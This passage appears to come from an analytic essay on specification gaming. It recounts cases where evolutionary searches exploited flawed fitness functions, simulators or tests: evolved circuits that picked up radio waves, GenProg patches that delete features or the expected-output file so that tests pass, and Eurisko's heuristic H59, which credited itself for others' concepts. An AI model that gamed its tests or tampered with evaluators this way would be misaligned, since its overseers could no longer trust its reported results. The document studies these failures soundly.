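| The same design, refined by genetic programming, 2002 | 34% smaller | 0.59 m |
| Evolution strategy, 2007 | 23% smaller | 23 m |

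The team measured the blur slightly differently in 2002 and 2007, so small differences between the percentages mean little, but the extra 22 metres seem not to have reduced the blur. The search did not select against the extra length because the fitness function did not penalize it.

The 2002 genetic algorithm limited lens thickness. It stored each design as a string of bits, which requires a minimum and a maximum for every number, and Beaulieu and colleagues capped the thickness of each lens at 250 mm. They thought this was generous enough to allow every physically feasible design. If a later design had a lens over 20 metres thick, no such cap can have applied to it. The fitness function had not had to include a limit on thickness because the encoding already set one.

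Whether the 23-metre system is an exploit depends on whose objective we use, because it is a fair answer to the contest puzzle but useless to anyone who wants a camera. The contest rules stated that there was "no upper limit on the size of the lens", and other solutions also used this freedom. *Monochromatic quartet explained*, a 1992 analysis of one of these with roots in photographic lenses, concedes that the design may not be practical but notes that the problem did not require it to be. The organisers had already agreed to any size, so the giant lens passes the test of what the designer would have agreed to before the run.

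Readers may confuse the two. Gagné and colleagues entered their work for a 2007 prize for evolved designs that rival human ones. In the written entry, they described the quartet result as significantly better than the 1990 designs, but they gave its length only in the slides.

The team does not report rerunning the quartet with a size limit, but its second problem came from a real client who had specified such limits. The whole system, from the first lens to the detector, had to be shorter than 44 mm, and no lens could be wider than 30 mm. Human experts had spent about 40 hours on their design. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, found that the evolved design was nearly twice as sharp on paper as the experts' design, which may be where the "factor of two" comes from.

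Simon Thibault, the optical designer on the team, then checked what would happen if a workshop built the two lenses. He simulated 20 copies of each, with small random errors in thickness, spacing and centring. On average, these errors increased the blur by 300% in the human design and by 850% in the evolved design. Nine out of ten copies of the human design would have a blur under 32 micrometres, compared with under 63 micrometres for the evolved design. Twenty copies is a small sample, but the evolved lens was clearly no longer the better of the two.

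The fitness function did not account for manufacturing errors. Thibault and colleagues say that an experienced designer would reject a fragile shape early on, but that this judgment is hard to quantify because it has more to do with "personal feeling". They think that adding sensitivity to manufacturing errors as a second objective could capture part of it.

The less famous lens is the better example of a missing requirement. The client had listed the size limits, the evolved design met them, and the drawing contained nothing absurd. An expert could see some warning signs, such as two thick lenses and sharply bent rays, but only a separate test showed how much they mattered.

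### Carbon atoms in one place

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. Candidate arrangements with lower energy under this model received better scores.

The search found arrangements with very low energy by putting every atom at the same point. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists were irritated and asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics. Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

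This is the least documented of the cases. Lehman and colleagues cite no paper for it, and they don't say which energy model the physicists used or what the second violation was. But the story is easy to believe, because a common formula has exactly this weakness. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶,

where A, B and C are positive constants chosen to suit the material. The first term is repulsion and the second is attraction. For suitable constants, the energy has a low point near the distance at which real atoms sit, and it rises if they move somewhat closer together. At very short distances, however, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy plunges towards minus infinity.

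A physicist who starts from a plausible molecule and nudges its atoms will never see the plunge in energy, because a hill of high energy is in the way. She can use the formula for years and have good reason to trust it. A genetic algorithm, however, may start from random positions and move atoms a long way in one mutation. If one pair of atoms lands on the wrong side of the hill, the structure scores better than every real molecule, and selection copies it.

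### Rocks that no geologist would draw

Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues wanted to work out what lies underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate layout of the rock with a standard criterion from geology, based on how well the recorded waves would line up if the layout were correct.

The search returned layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) records the verdict, quoted by Lehman and colleagues, that the layouts could not pass for a solution with "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

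The criterion may have measured what it was supposed to. Echoes carry limited information, so very different arrangements of rock can fit them about equally well. If we know only that two layers are 100 metres thick together, 50 and 50 fits as well as 1 and 99. A geologist narrows the choice using what she knows about how rock forms, usually before she scores anything. The criterion had worked for people who gave it only sensible layouts, so nobody had needed it to reject piles of boulders.

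Lehman and colleagues don't describe a repair. The original title suggests that the experimenters still used the result to find out what was wrong with the criterion.

The people running this search were pleased with the result until someone with different training looked at it and caught the failure. The failure was less obvious than the tower's, since anyone can see that falling over isn't walking.

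### Food and poison in turns

Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. For this they needed networks that could learn during their own lifetimes. They showed each network a series of objects several times and rewarded or punished it for eating them. In each generation, they changed which objects were poisonous so that no network could inherit the answer.

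Lehman and colleagues report that some networks scored very well with almost no internal connections. These networks ignored most of their sensory inputs, including those that identified the object in front of them. This alerted the researchers to a problem, because a network can't learn that a mushroom is poisonous without detecting the mushroom.

The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could do well by refusing an object if the last one was food and eating it if the last one was poison. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. When each object is equally likely to be food or poison, regardless of what came before, a network that ignores the objects is right only half the time, and one that learns can do better.

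The researchers had deliberately blocked one shortcut, inherited knowledge, but unknowingly left another open. Testing the networks on new objects would not have revealed the second shortcut if those objects also alternated, so the failure was an exploit rather than ordinary overfitting.

This kind of false result is also more dangerous than a useless lens. An optician could not build the 23-metre system, so the flaw would be discovered, but Ellefsen and his colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about how learning evolves. If the networks had been bigger and messier, the trick might have been much harder to spot, and the high scores could have been mistaken for evidence of learning.

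### What the designers knew and did not write

Lehman and colleagues give one explanation for the lens, the carbon and the rocks. Experts leave implicit knowledge out of the fitness function because the solutions it would rule out are too ridiculous for them to think of. This also explains the falling creatures. Sims knew that walking means moving under one's own power, but he had no reason to write that down until a tower scored well by falling over.

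I think this explanation is right but incomplete. Every measure people use leaves something out, and most work well enough. Ground speed is a good way to compare horses, because a horse can't become 20 metres tall. The energy model worked on molecules whose atoms were a normal distance apart, and the seismic criterion worked on layouts that geologists had drawn. In each case, people had only checked the measure on a narrow range of candidates, and something other than the measure kept candidates inside that range. A genetic algorithm removes that restriction, because it can produce any candidate the genome can express. The missing requirement starts to matter once the search leaves the range that people have checked.

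Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same pattern in their work on proxies. This pattern also explains why the lens team's 2002 designs stayed a reasonable size even though the fitness function did not include size. The 250 mm cap limited the search to lenses that someone might conceivably build.

The food experiment fits less neatly, because its networks weren't extreme and the fault was in the order of the test cases. Still, the researchers had assumed that only a network that learned could score well, which was presumably true of the networks they had in mind.

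Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes other people's surprises look predictable, and it could also make us credit designers with requirements they never held. Outside the quartet, though, there is little doubt that the designers held the missing requirement. Any physicist, for example, would have said that 60 atoms can't share a single point.

It is harder to say how many such requirements a typical problem has. Sims needed one change to stop his creatures falling over, and randomising the order was enough to fix the food experiment. The physicists patched their model once, found another violation and gave up, so nobody knows how many more patches it needed.

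## How do evolved solutions exploit simulators and physical hardware?

A fitness function can specify the right goal and still select the wrong candidate if the equipment that measures the candidates makes errors. That equipment is often a simulator, which usually runs much faster than real time and so lets a search go through far more generations than it could with physical robots. Some of this speed comes from approximations that programmers check mainly on ordinary motion, but a genetic algorithm soon produces unusual motion.

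### Free energy from time steps

According to Lehman and colleagues, when Sims evolved his block creatures to swim, some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. The cause was Euler's method, a simple way to calculate motion in short time steps. It assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each step, which is never quite true, so every step adds a small error.

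For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, we can work out the error exactly. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity, h the time step and ω the rate of swing in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. Euler's method replaces x with x + hv, and v with v − hω²x. The energy of the part is proportional to v² + ω²x², and putting in the new values gives

new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy.

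In reality the energy would stay the same. With a time step of one millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which water drag would easily hide. A part that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 51 every second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but this pattern matches Lehman and colleagues' account that the method worked well for typical motion and broke down for fast motion.

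Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the search produced creatures that moved without breaking the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells, using a simulator that set its time step automatically to save computing time. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps, so robots with few cells got longer steps. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

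The push gave the cell energy it hadn't spent. If the simulated ground pushes back like a stiff spring, a cell that presses into it gradually spends energy on the way in and gets the same amount back on the way out. But a cell that lands below the surface in a single time step gets the push without having spent that energy. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, so if a step ten times as long lets the cell sink ten times as deep, the cell gains 100 times as much energy.

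Cheney's team raised the minimum size, added damping wherever a robot touched the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The original method of choosing the time step was arguably the root of the problem, because it made the simulation's accuracy depend on the robot's body.

### A braking force that came out as zero

In 1997, Robert Feldt used genetic programming to evolve programs that bring landing aircraft to a stop. Each plane hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the program had to stop planes of 4,000 to 25,000 kg, landing at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to keep the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g and the force on the hook below what the plane's structure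 could bear. The fitness function added up penalties, so a perfect program scored zero.

The task looked hard because the program had to brake firmly from the start without ever braking too hard. A plane landing at 100 metres per second must slow down at about 1.5 g on average to stop in time. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues report that he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and then suspected the simulator. The winning programs created a force so large that the computer could not store the number and it rolled over to zero, so they received no penalty for stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

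That account leaves some gaps. A plane with no braking force on it would run off the end, which also carried a penalty, so the false zero presumably affected the stress readings and not the plane's simulated movement. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinity when they overflow, while integers roll over. They also put the planes on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt describes a runway.

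His published results look nothing like the suspicious early ones, so he had presumably fixed the force calculation by then. He ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 landings, and they failed about 1,300 on average. The task had seemed almost trivial with the bug in place, but Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, concludes that it had proved too hard for the algorithm.

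In the 1998 paper, Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure". He had hoped to evolve many different programs and let them vote, so that one program's mistake would not matter. Voting does not help if all the programs evolved in the same faulty simulator.

Feldt then used evolved programs to learn about the problem itself. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes 400 evolved brake programs and maps how many of them failed at each combination of weight and speed. Many braked light, fast planes too hard. Other failures clustered around a few combinations, next to the only points at which the requirements gave a limit for the hook. Feldt suggested asking the client whether the limit should vary smoothly instead. None of the programs overloaded the cable, so a weaker,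 cheaper cable might be enough. He cautioned that what is hard for evolved programs may not be hard for human programmers.

The search's ability to find bugs, which spoiled the brake experiment, is useful when the designer wants to find them. By 2002, Feldt had built a workbench in which the developer writes the program and the search looks for tests. The search assembles sequences of test steps that make the program behave in new ways, and the developer decides whether each behaviour is correct. In a case study, the workbench exposed faults in both a program and its specification, though Feldt had tried it only on small problems. Lehman and colleagues trace this line of work back to the brake experiment and count it among the early contributions to what is now called search-based software engineering.

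### Walls and opponents that gave way

In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train a team of robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots will learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues blame a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, though they don't say what it was. The developers had relied on the engine to make walls impassable, much as the lens team's first encoding had kept the glass thin, so their fitness function had no need to mention climbing. (Evolutionary search has also found bugs in a commercial game, Atari's Q*bert.)

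In a tournament, the weak part of the evaluator can be the other competitors' programs. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that chose its squares through an exponential function, so a modest internal signal could produce a move to a very distant square. For instance, an input of 14 gives a coordinate of more than a million.

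The search found that opening with a distant move won many matches, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the piece, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side needs a terabyte of memory, far more than any student's computer had in 1997.

The move was arguably legal on an infinite board, and the network did win. But a piece a million squares away doesn't help get five in a row, and an opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have gained a free turn. The network scored highly because its opponents all stored the board differently, and the tic-tac-toe project was not meant to reward exploiting that.

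### A circuit that used more than its wiring

A designer can avoid simulator bugs by building and testing every candidate in hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can quickly rewire. He used a 10-by-10 square of cells in one corner of the chip. A genome of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its four neighbours.

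The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or with components that introduce a delay, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats every thousandth of a second. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals about 100,000 times as long as its parts' reaction times, which many people thought was impossible.

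The genetic algorithm kept 50 circuits. It played each of them five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst to give a reading i. The fitness function was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

A circuit scores well if its average output differs between the two tones, and the absolute value lets either tone be the high one. A plain wire from input to output gave a reading about 0.7% higher for the slow tone because of quirks in the measurement. If the constants k₁ and k₂ had been equal, the wire would have scored above zero, and Thompson found that the search could never get past such circuits. He therefore chose k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, which gave the wire a score of exactly zero.

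| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz, a rough copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, with rare spikes |
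| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The run continued to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks. The strange waveforms are a clue to how the circuit works. Digital designers use transistors as switches that are either on or off, but a transistor is physically an amplifier and can also take values in between. The fitness function did not rule out circuits that used these intermediate values.

Thompson then looked for the cells that affected how the circuit worked. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. Next, a program froze randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1, retested the circuit and left a cell frozen if the score did not fall. Freezing some cells in the top-left corner hurt performance too little for the program to detect, so he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for stray spikes.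 He was left with a working core of 32 cells.

Some of those 32 had no path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In the paper, freezing one of those in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, although popular retellings claim that the circuit stops working if these "disconnected" cells are removed. One cell elsewhere was essential even though its own output went nowhere, but it was not fully separate, because two of the circuit's working connections also ran through it.

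To test the effect of temperature, Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. During the evolutionary run, the chip's case had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43°C, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the slow tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the physical properties of its parts, which change with temperature.

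In his 1996 paper, Thompson predicts that the circuit would fail on another chip but does not test this, though many accounts also say that it failed when he copied it to one. He moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, where the former best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The same thing happened when he moved the new population back.

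### An oscillator that was really a radio

Thompson's circuit appears to have kept time with parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small charges in wires and components. Paul Layzell hoped to use the same effect for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Oscillators normally need capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, joined by programmable switches on a board he had designed.

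Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation gave selection nothing to work with. Layzell therefore decided to reward any strong output, even if it was noise. The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |) if f is above 60 Hz, and

fitness = a otherwise.

Here a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those samples, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency, and the final bracket is largest when f equals the target frequency. The 60 Hz threshold excluded the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from the room.

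Retellings tend to leave out that ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The reward for strong output had already favoured amplifiers, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well over the two thousandths of a second that the 20 samples covered.

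A radio also needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the copper tracks of the board as the aerial, connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. As evidence, Bird and Layzell report that when someone brought a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed.

The evolved radio is a clear exploit. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, but this one picked up a signal from the computers in the room, so it was not an oscillator even when it scored well. This happened partly because the fitness formula rewarded noise and partly because the sampling time was too short to distinguish a drifting signal from a stable one.

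Even the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as part of their wiring, and stopped when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but after Layzell loaded them onto the board again, they worked with the iron on or off. They failed only if he set the switches in a different order, so they probably relied on electric charge left behind by the loading sequence, which the jolt from the iron had disturbed.

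Bird and Layzell present the evolved radio as only the second device to have built itself a new kind of sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask grew from iron threads in 1958. They argue that a simulation could practically never do this, because the experimenter has to program in advance every way the world can affect a device. That seems right about radio waves, which a simulated circuit can't receive unless someone has included them. But simulators also produce interactions that their programmers didn't foresee, such as when a robot's body size affected how deep it could sink into the floor.

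### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a candidate's performance in simulation and in the real world. If a robot walks 10 metres in the simulator and 8 metres on a real floor, its reality gap is 2 metres.

A gap between simulated and real performance is an exploit when the candidate owes its score to the simulator's error, as the vibrating soft robots did. If the real floor is just more slippery than the simulated one and the robot still walks, the gap is not an exploit. Selection makes large gaps more likely because it favors candidates whose scores are too high, just as the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. A simulator that is accurate for the average candidate may therefore be badly wrong about the winner.

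Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, points out that standard circuit simulators model transistors as engineers normally use them. Evolved circuits are often most interesting where they use transistors in other ways, so these designs are unlikely to work once built. Of four evolved analogue circuits that Layzell lists from earlier work, researchers had built only two, both of them Thompson's.

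A simulator can also make a working design appear to fail. Layzell's oscillators worked on the bench but did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance he expected in the physical circuit. A search that used that simulator would have discarded working designs.

Some failures in simulation involve no reality gap. Sims's falling towers did not depend on a fault in the simulated physics. NERO's robots were never meant to leave the game, so their wall-climbing can be judged only against what the developers intended.

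Designers can't always avoid the gap between simulation and reality by skipping the simulator. Barlow and Oh, who evolved controllers for unmanned aircraft, call real-world performance "the true test", but they tested extensively in simulation first because a poor controller can destroy the aircraft. Testing on hardware also leaves a gap between conditions on the test bench and conditions in use. Thompson proposed to narrow that gap by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

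### Was Thompson's circuit an exploit?

Thompson's circuit did its task, though people often tell its story alongside that of the radio as if both had cheated. It also handled new tones, giving a steady 5 volts for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for all those below 1.6 kHz. The circuit used real physical effects, whereas the soft robots' free energy existed only in simulation.

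The circuit also passes the test of what its designer would have agreed to before the run. Thompson wanted to find out what a search could do if it was free to use all the physics of the chip, so he deliberately dropped the rules that let digital designers ignore that physics. The circuit succeeded by that objective. When it proved sensitive to temperature, he wrote that it worked over the whole range it had experienced and that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

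A manufacturer who wanted to load one design onto thousands of chips would judge the circuit differently, as overfitted to one patch of silicon in one room. Layzell calls its temperature range small by conventional standards, and the 7% loss after a move of a few millimetres at most suggests that other chips would cause trouble too. The manufacturer would detect the problem as soon as she applied the same fitness function somewhere else, and wider testing during the run might well prevent it. According to Feldt's thesis, Thompson and Layzell later varied the conditions during the search and evolved a circuit that tolerated changes in temperature.

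She could also retune the circuit for every chip. If each chip needed 100 generations, as the second region did, with 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, retuning would take about seven hours per chip. That might be acceptable for a single scientific instrument, but not for a mass-produced telephone.

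## What happens when programs are evolved to pass tests?

A search that evolves software can avoid the gap between simulation and reality, because it can run each candidate on the kind of computer that will run the finished program. It can also score candidates with tests that programmers already rely on, but a candidate can pass those tests and still be wrong in ways they don't check. This field has the best measurements of evolved failures, because researchers have re-examined hundreds of machine-generated repairs and counted how many fixed the bug.

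### How GenProg repairs a program

Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg in 2009 to repair C programs. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. The program passes most of the tests, which describe behaviour the repair must preserve, and fails at least one, which exposes the bug.

Each candidate is an edited version of the program. Early versions of GenProg evolved the whole program, and later ones evolved only the list of edits, called the patch (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*). An edit deletes a statement, or copies or moves one from somewhere else in the same program. GenProg doesn't write new statements or change part of an existing one. If a condition uses "less than" where it should use "at most", GenProg can't correct the sign, but it can delete the whole conditional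 statement or copy in a correct one if the program contains it. The designers assumed that a large program already contains the code needed for most of its own repairs.

Fitness is the number of tests a candidate passes, and the run stops when a candidate passes them all. Suppose there are 100 tests and the faulty program passes 99. A candidate that is one line short of a proper repair probably also scores 99, the same as an unchanged copy of the program, so selection has little basis for favoring it. The run accepts the first candidate that passes all 100 tests, whether or not it repairs the fault.

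### Passing without repairing

One of the first programs GenProg was used to repair was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. Weimer (2013) recalls in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that five tests covered normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST handling altogether. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

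The sorting program that returned an empty list came from an evaluation at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. To rule out empty lists, the tests also had to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. One candidate deleted the file and printed nothing, and the tests counted this as a match. According to Lehman and colleagues, the other candidates then also received perfect scores, although they were still broken.

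Unlike most exploits, this one gave the first candidate to use it no advantage over the rest of the population. Selection stops once all candidates have the same score. But a repair run ends at the first perfect score, so the deletion was enough to ruin the run.

GenProg's users also limited each candidate's processor time so that endless loops would not stall the search. Some candidates avoided this limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues say whether these programs also passed the output tests.

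Other candidates allocated memory until the operating system started killing processes, sometimes including GenProg itself. Some sent developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service suspected a spammer. Weimer gives no indication that these behaviors raised a score, so they look like accidents rather than exploits.

### Eurisko's false credits

The candidate that deleted the answer file changed the evaluator instead of improving its own output. Something similar happened about 30 years earlier in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford to make discoveries in mathematics, games and other fields.

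Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for extreme examples". It could also create new heuristics and rate them. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program kept a record for each concept and each heuristic, which included its worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the person or heuristic that had created it.

During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic, usually known as H59, kept rising. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that it did nothing useful. It found the concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their creator. Its rating presumably rose because Eurisko gave heuristics credit for the concepts they had created. This was possible because Eurisko's heuristics could change the records that determined their own ratings, just as GenProg's candidates could delete the answer file.

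Eurisko was not strictly a genetic algorithm. Its heuristics guided most of the changes, which a genetic algorithm would make at random. Lenat also reviewed the results every morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. But the program did vary its heuristics, rate them and favour the highly rated ones, and that was enough for H59 to succeed.

Some of the loopholes that Eurisko found were welcome. Lenat used it to design fleets for a space-war tournament, which it won in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This trick wouldn't help a real navy, but it was a valid solution because Lenat's goal was to win the tournament.

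### From 55 repairs to 2

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from large open-source programs, including Python and PHP. The result made GenProg the best-known system for automated program repair.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) retested the published patches and also examined two related systems, AE and RSRepair. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if it removed the defect. The table counts bugs with at least one such patch.

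| System | Search method | Bugs tried | Reported fixed | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | Adaptive search that skips some equivalent patches | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

RSRepair reportedly fixed all 24 bugs it was tested on, but this score is less impressive because all 24 came from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly fixed. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was nothing to repair.

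GenProg's count fell from 55 bugs to 18 because the evaluation scripts had errors. For the other 37 bugs, none of the reported patches passed the tests they were supposed to have passed. One cause was the test scripts for libtiff, an image-handling library. Of its 78 scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and did not check the image.

The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could break the test script as well as the program under test. If the script crashed, the operating system recorded the crash in one part of a status number, but GenProg read only another part, which was zero, so it accepted the patch. Qi and colleagues' conference slides (2015) show an accepted PHP patch that makes the program exit immediately with code 0. Weimer had told an audience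 about the crashes in 2013.

GenProg produced patches that gave the right output on every test for 18 bugs, but it correctly fixed only 2 of them. Faulty scripts don't explain the other 16, because Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed errors in each of those patches. Typically, only one of the original tests used a certain feature, and it failed because of the bug. The patch removed the feature or the check that caused the failure, and the other tests still passed.

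One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which restored an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

Many of the patches that passed because of script errors also meet the definition of a fitness exploit, since GenProg selected them for undeserved scores. But a programmer can correct a script in a few lines, while preventing the gzip patch requires someone to notice that decompression has no proper test.

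Researchers in program repair call these wrong patches overfitted. A single new test of the missing feature exposes them, but more tests of the features already covered would not, just as more tests of order would not have caught the empty list.

### Kali, which only deletes code

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion or a single statement that returns from a function or exits the program early. They therefore built Kali, a system that patches programs by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, making a function return early, or deleting a statement or block. Kali has no population or mutation and tries candidate patches in a fixed order. It had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try for each bug that it or another system had plausibly patched.

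Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3. AE also repaired 3 bugs correctly, and GenProg repaired 2. A difference of one repair means little, but there is no sign that GenProg's more elaborate search helped.

GenProg, AE and Kali each found a correct patch for exactly one in nine of the bugs for which they found a plausible one. RSRepair's rate was one in five, but it found plausible patches for only ten bugs. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence that a patch was correct, whatever kind of search had produced it. The pattern was similar in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), which Qi and colleagues cite, tested GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs. Of the 42 plausible patches examined by hand, only 8 were undoubtedly correct.

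Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three bugs that Kali fixed, the human developers had also only deleted a conditional statement. Even Kali's wrong patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' repair, so they could help a programmer find the bug.

People may not notice that a patch is wrong when they read it. An earlier study concluded that developers maintained code containing GenProg's patches as accurately as human-patched code, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues note that this is less surprising if most of the patches just remove code. They found no indication of whether any of the developers had realised that the patches were wrong.

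### What stronger tests did

Lehman and colleagues write that, in the anecdotes they collected, better fitness functions or bans on certain behaviour eventually led GenProg to real repairs. One extra test was enough for the web server, which supports this. Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy on the large programs. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch.

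GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, and all were wrong. When Qi and colleagues added two more tests and ran it again, it found no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could not express the correct repairs. A study that Qi and colleagues cite found that only 3–17% of more than 7,000 human-written changes to six open-source programs could be built entirely from existing lines. If no candidate can be correct, blocking every exploit leaves the search with nothing to return. That is still better for the user, because returning nothing won't open a security hole.

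Another possible reason is that the fitness function was flat, since most of the bugs had only one failing test. RSRepair, which has no selection, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg. The reruns used the same random seeds as the original runs, so a longer search might still have found a few more repairs.

### Wrong patches greatly outnumber right ones

Systems that can write more kinds of repair do better in some ways. Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of Qi's co-authors, built SPR and Prophet, which can write new conditions and swap variables or constants. Both generate patches from templates rather than by evolution, and test the most promising first. SPR ranks the patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a model trained on successful human patches.

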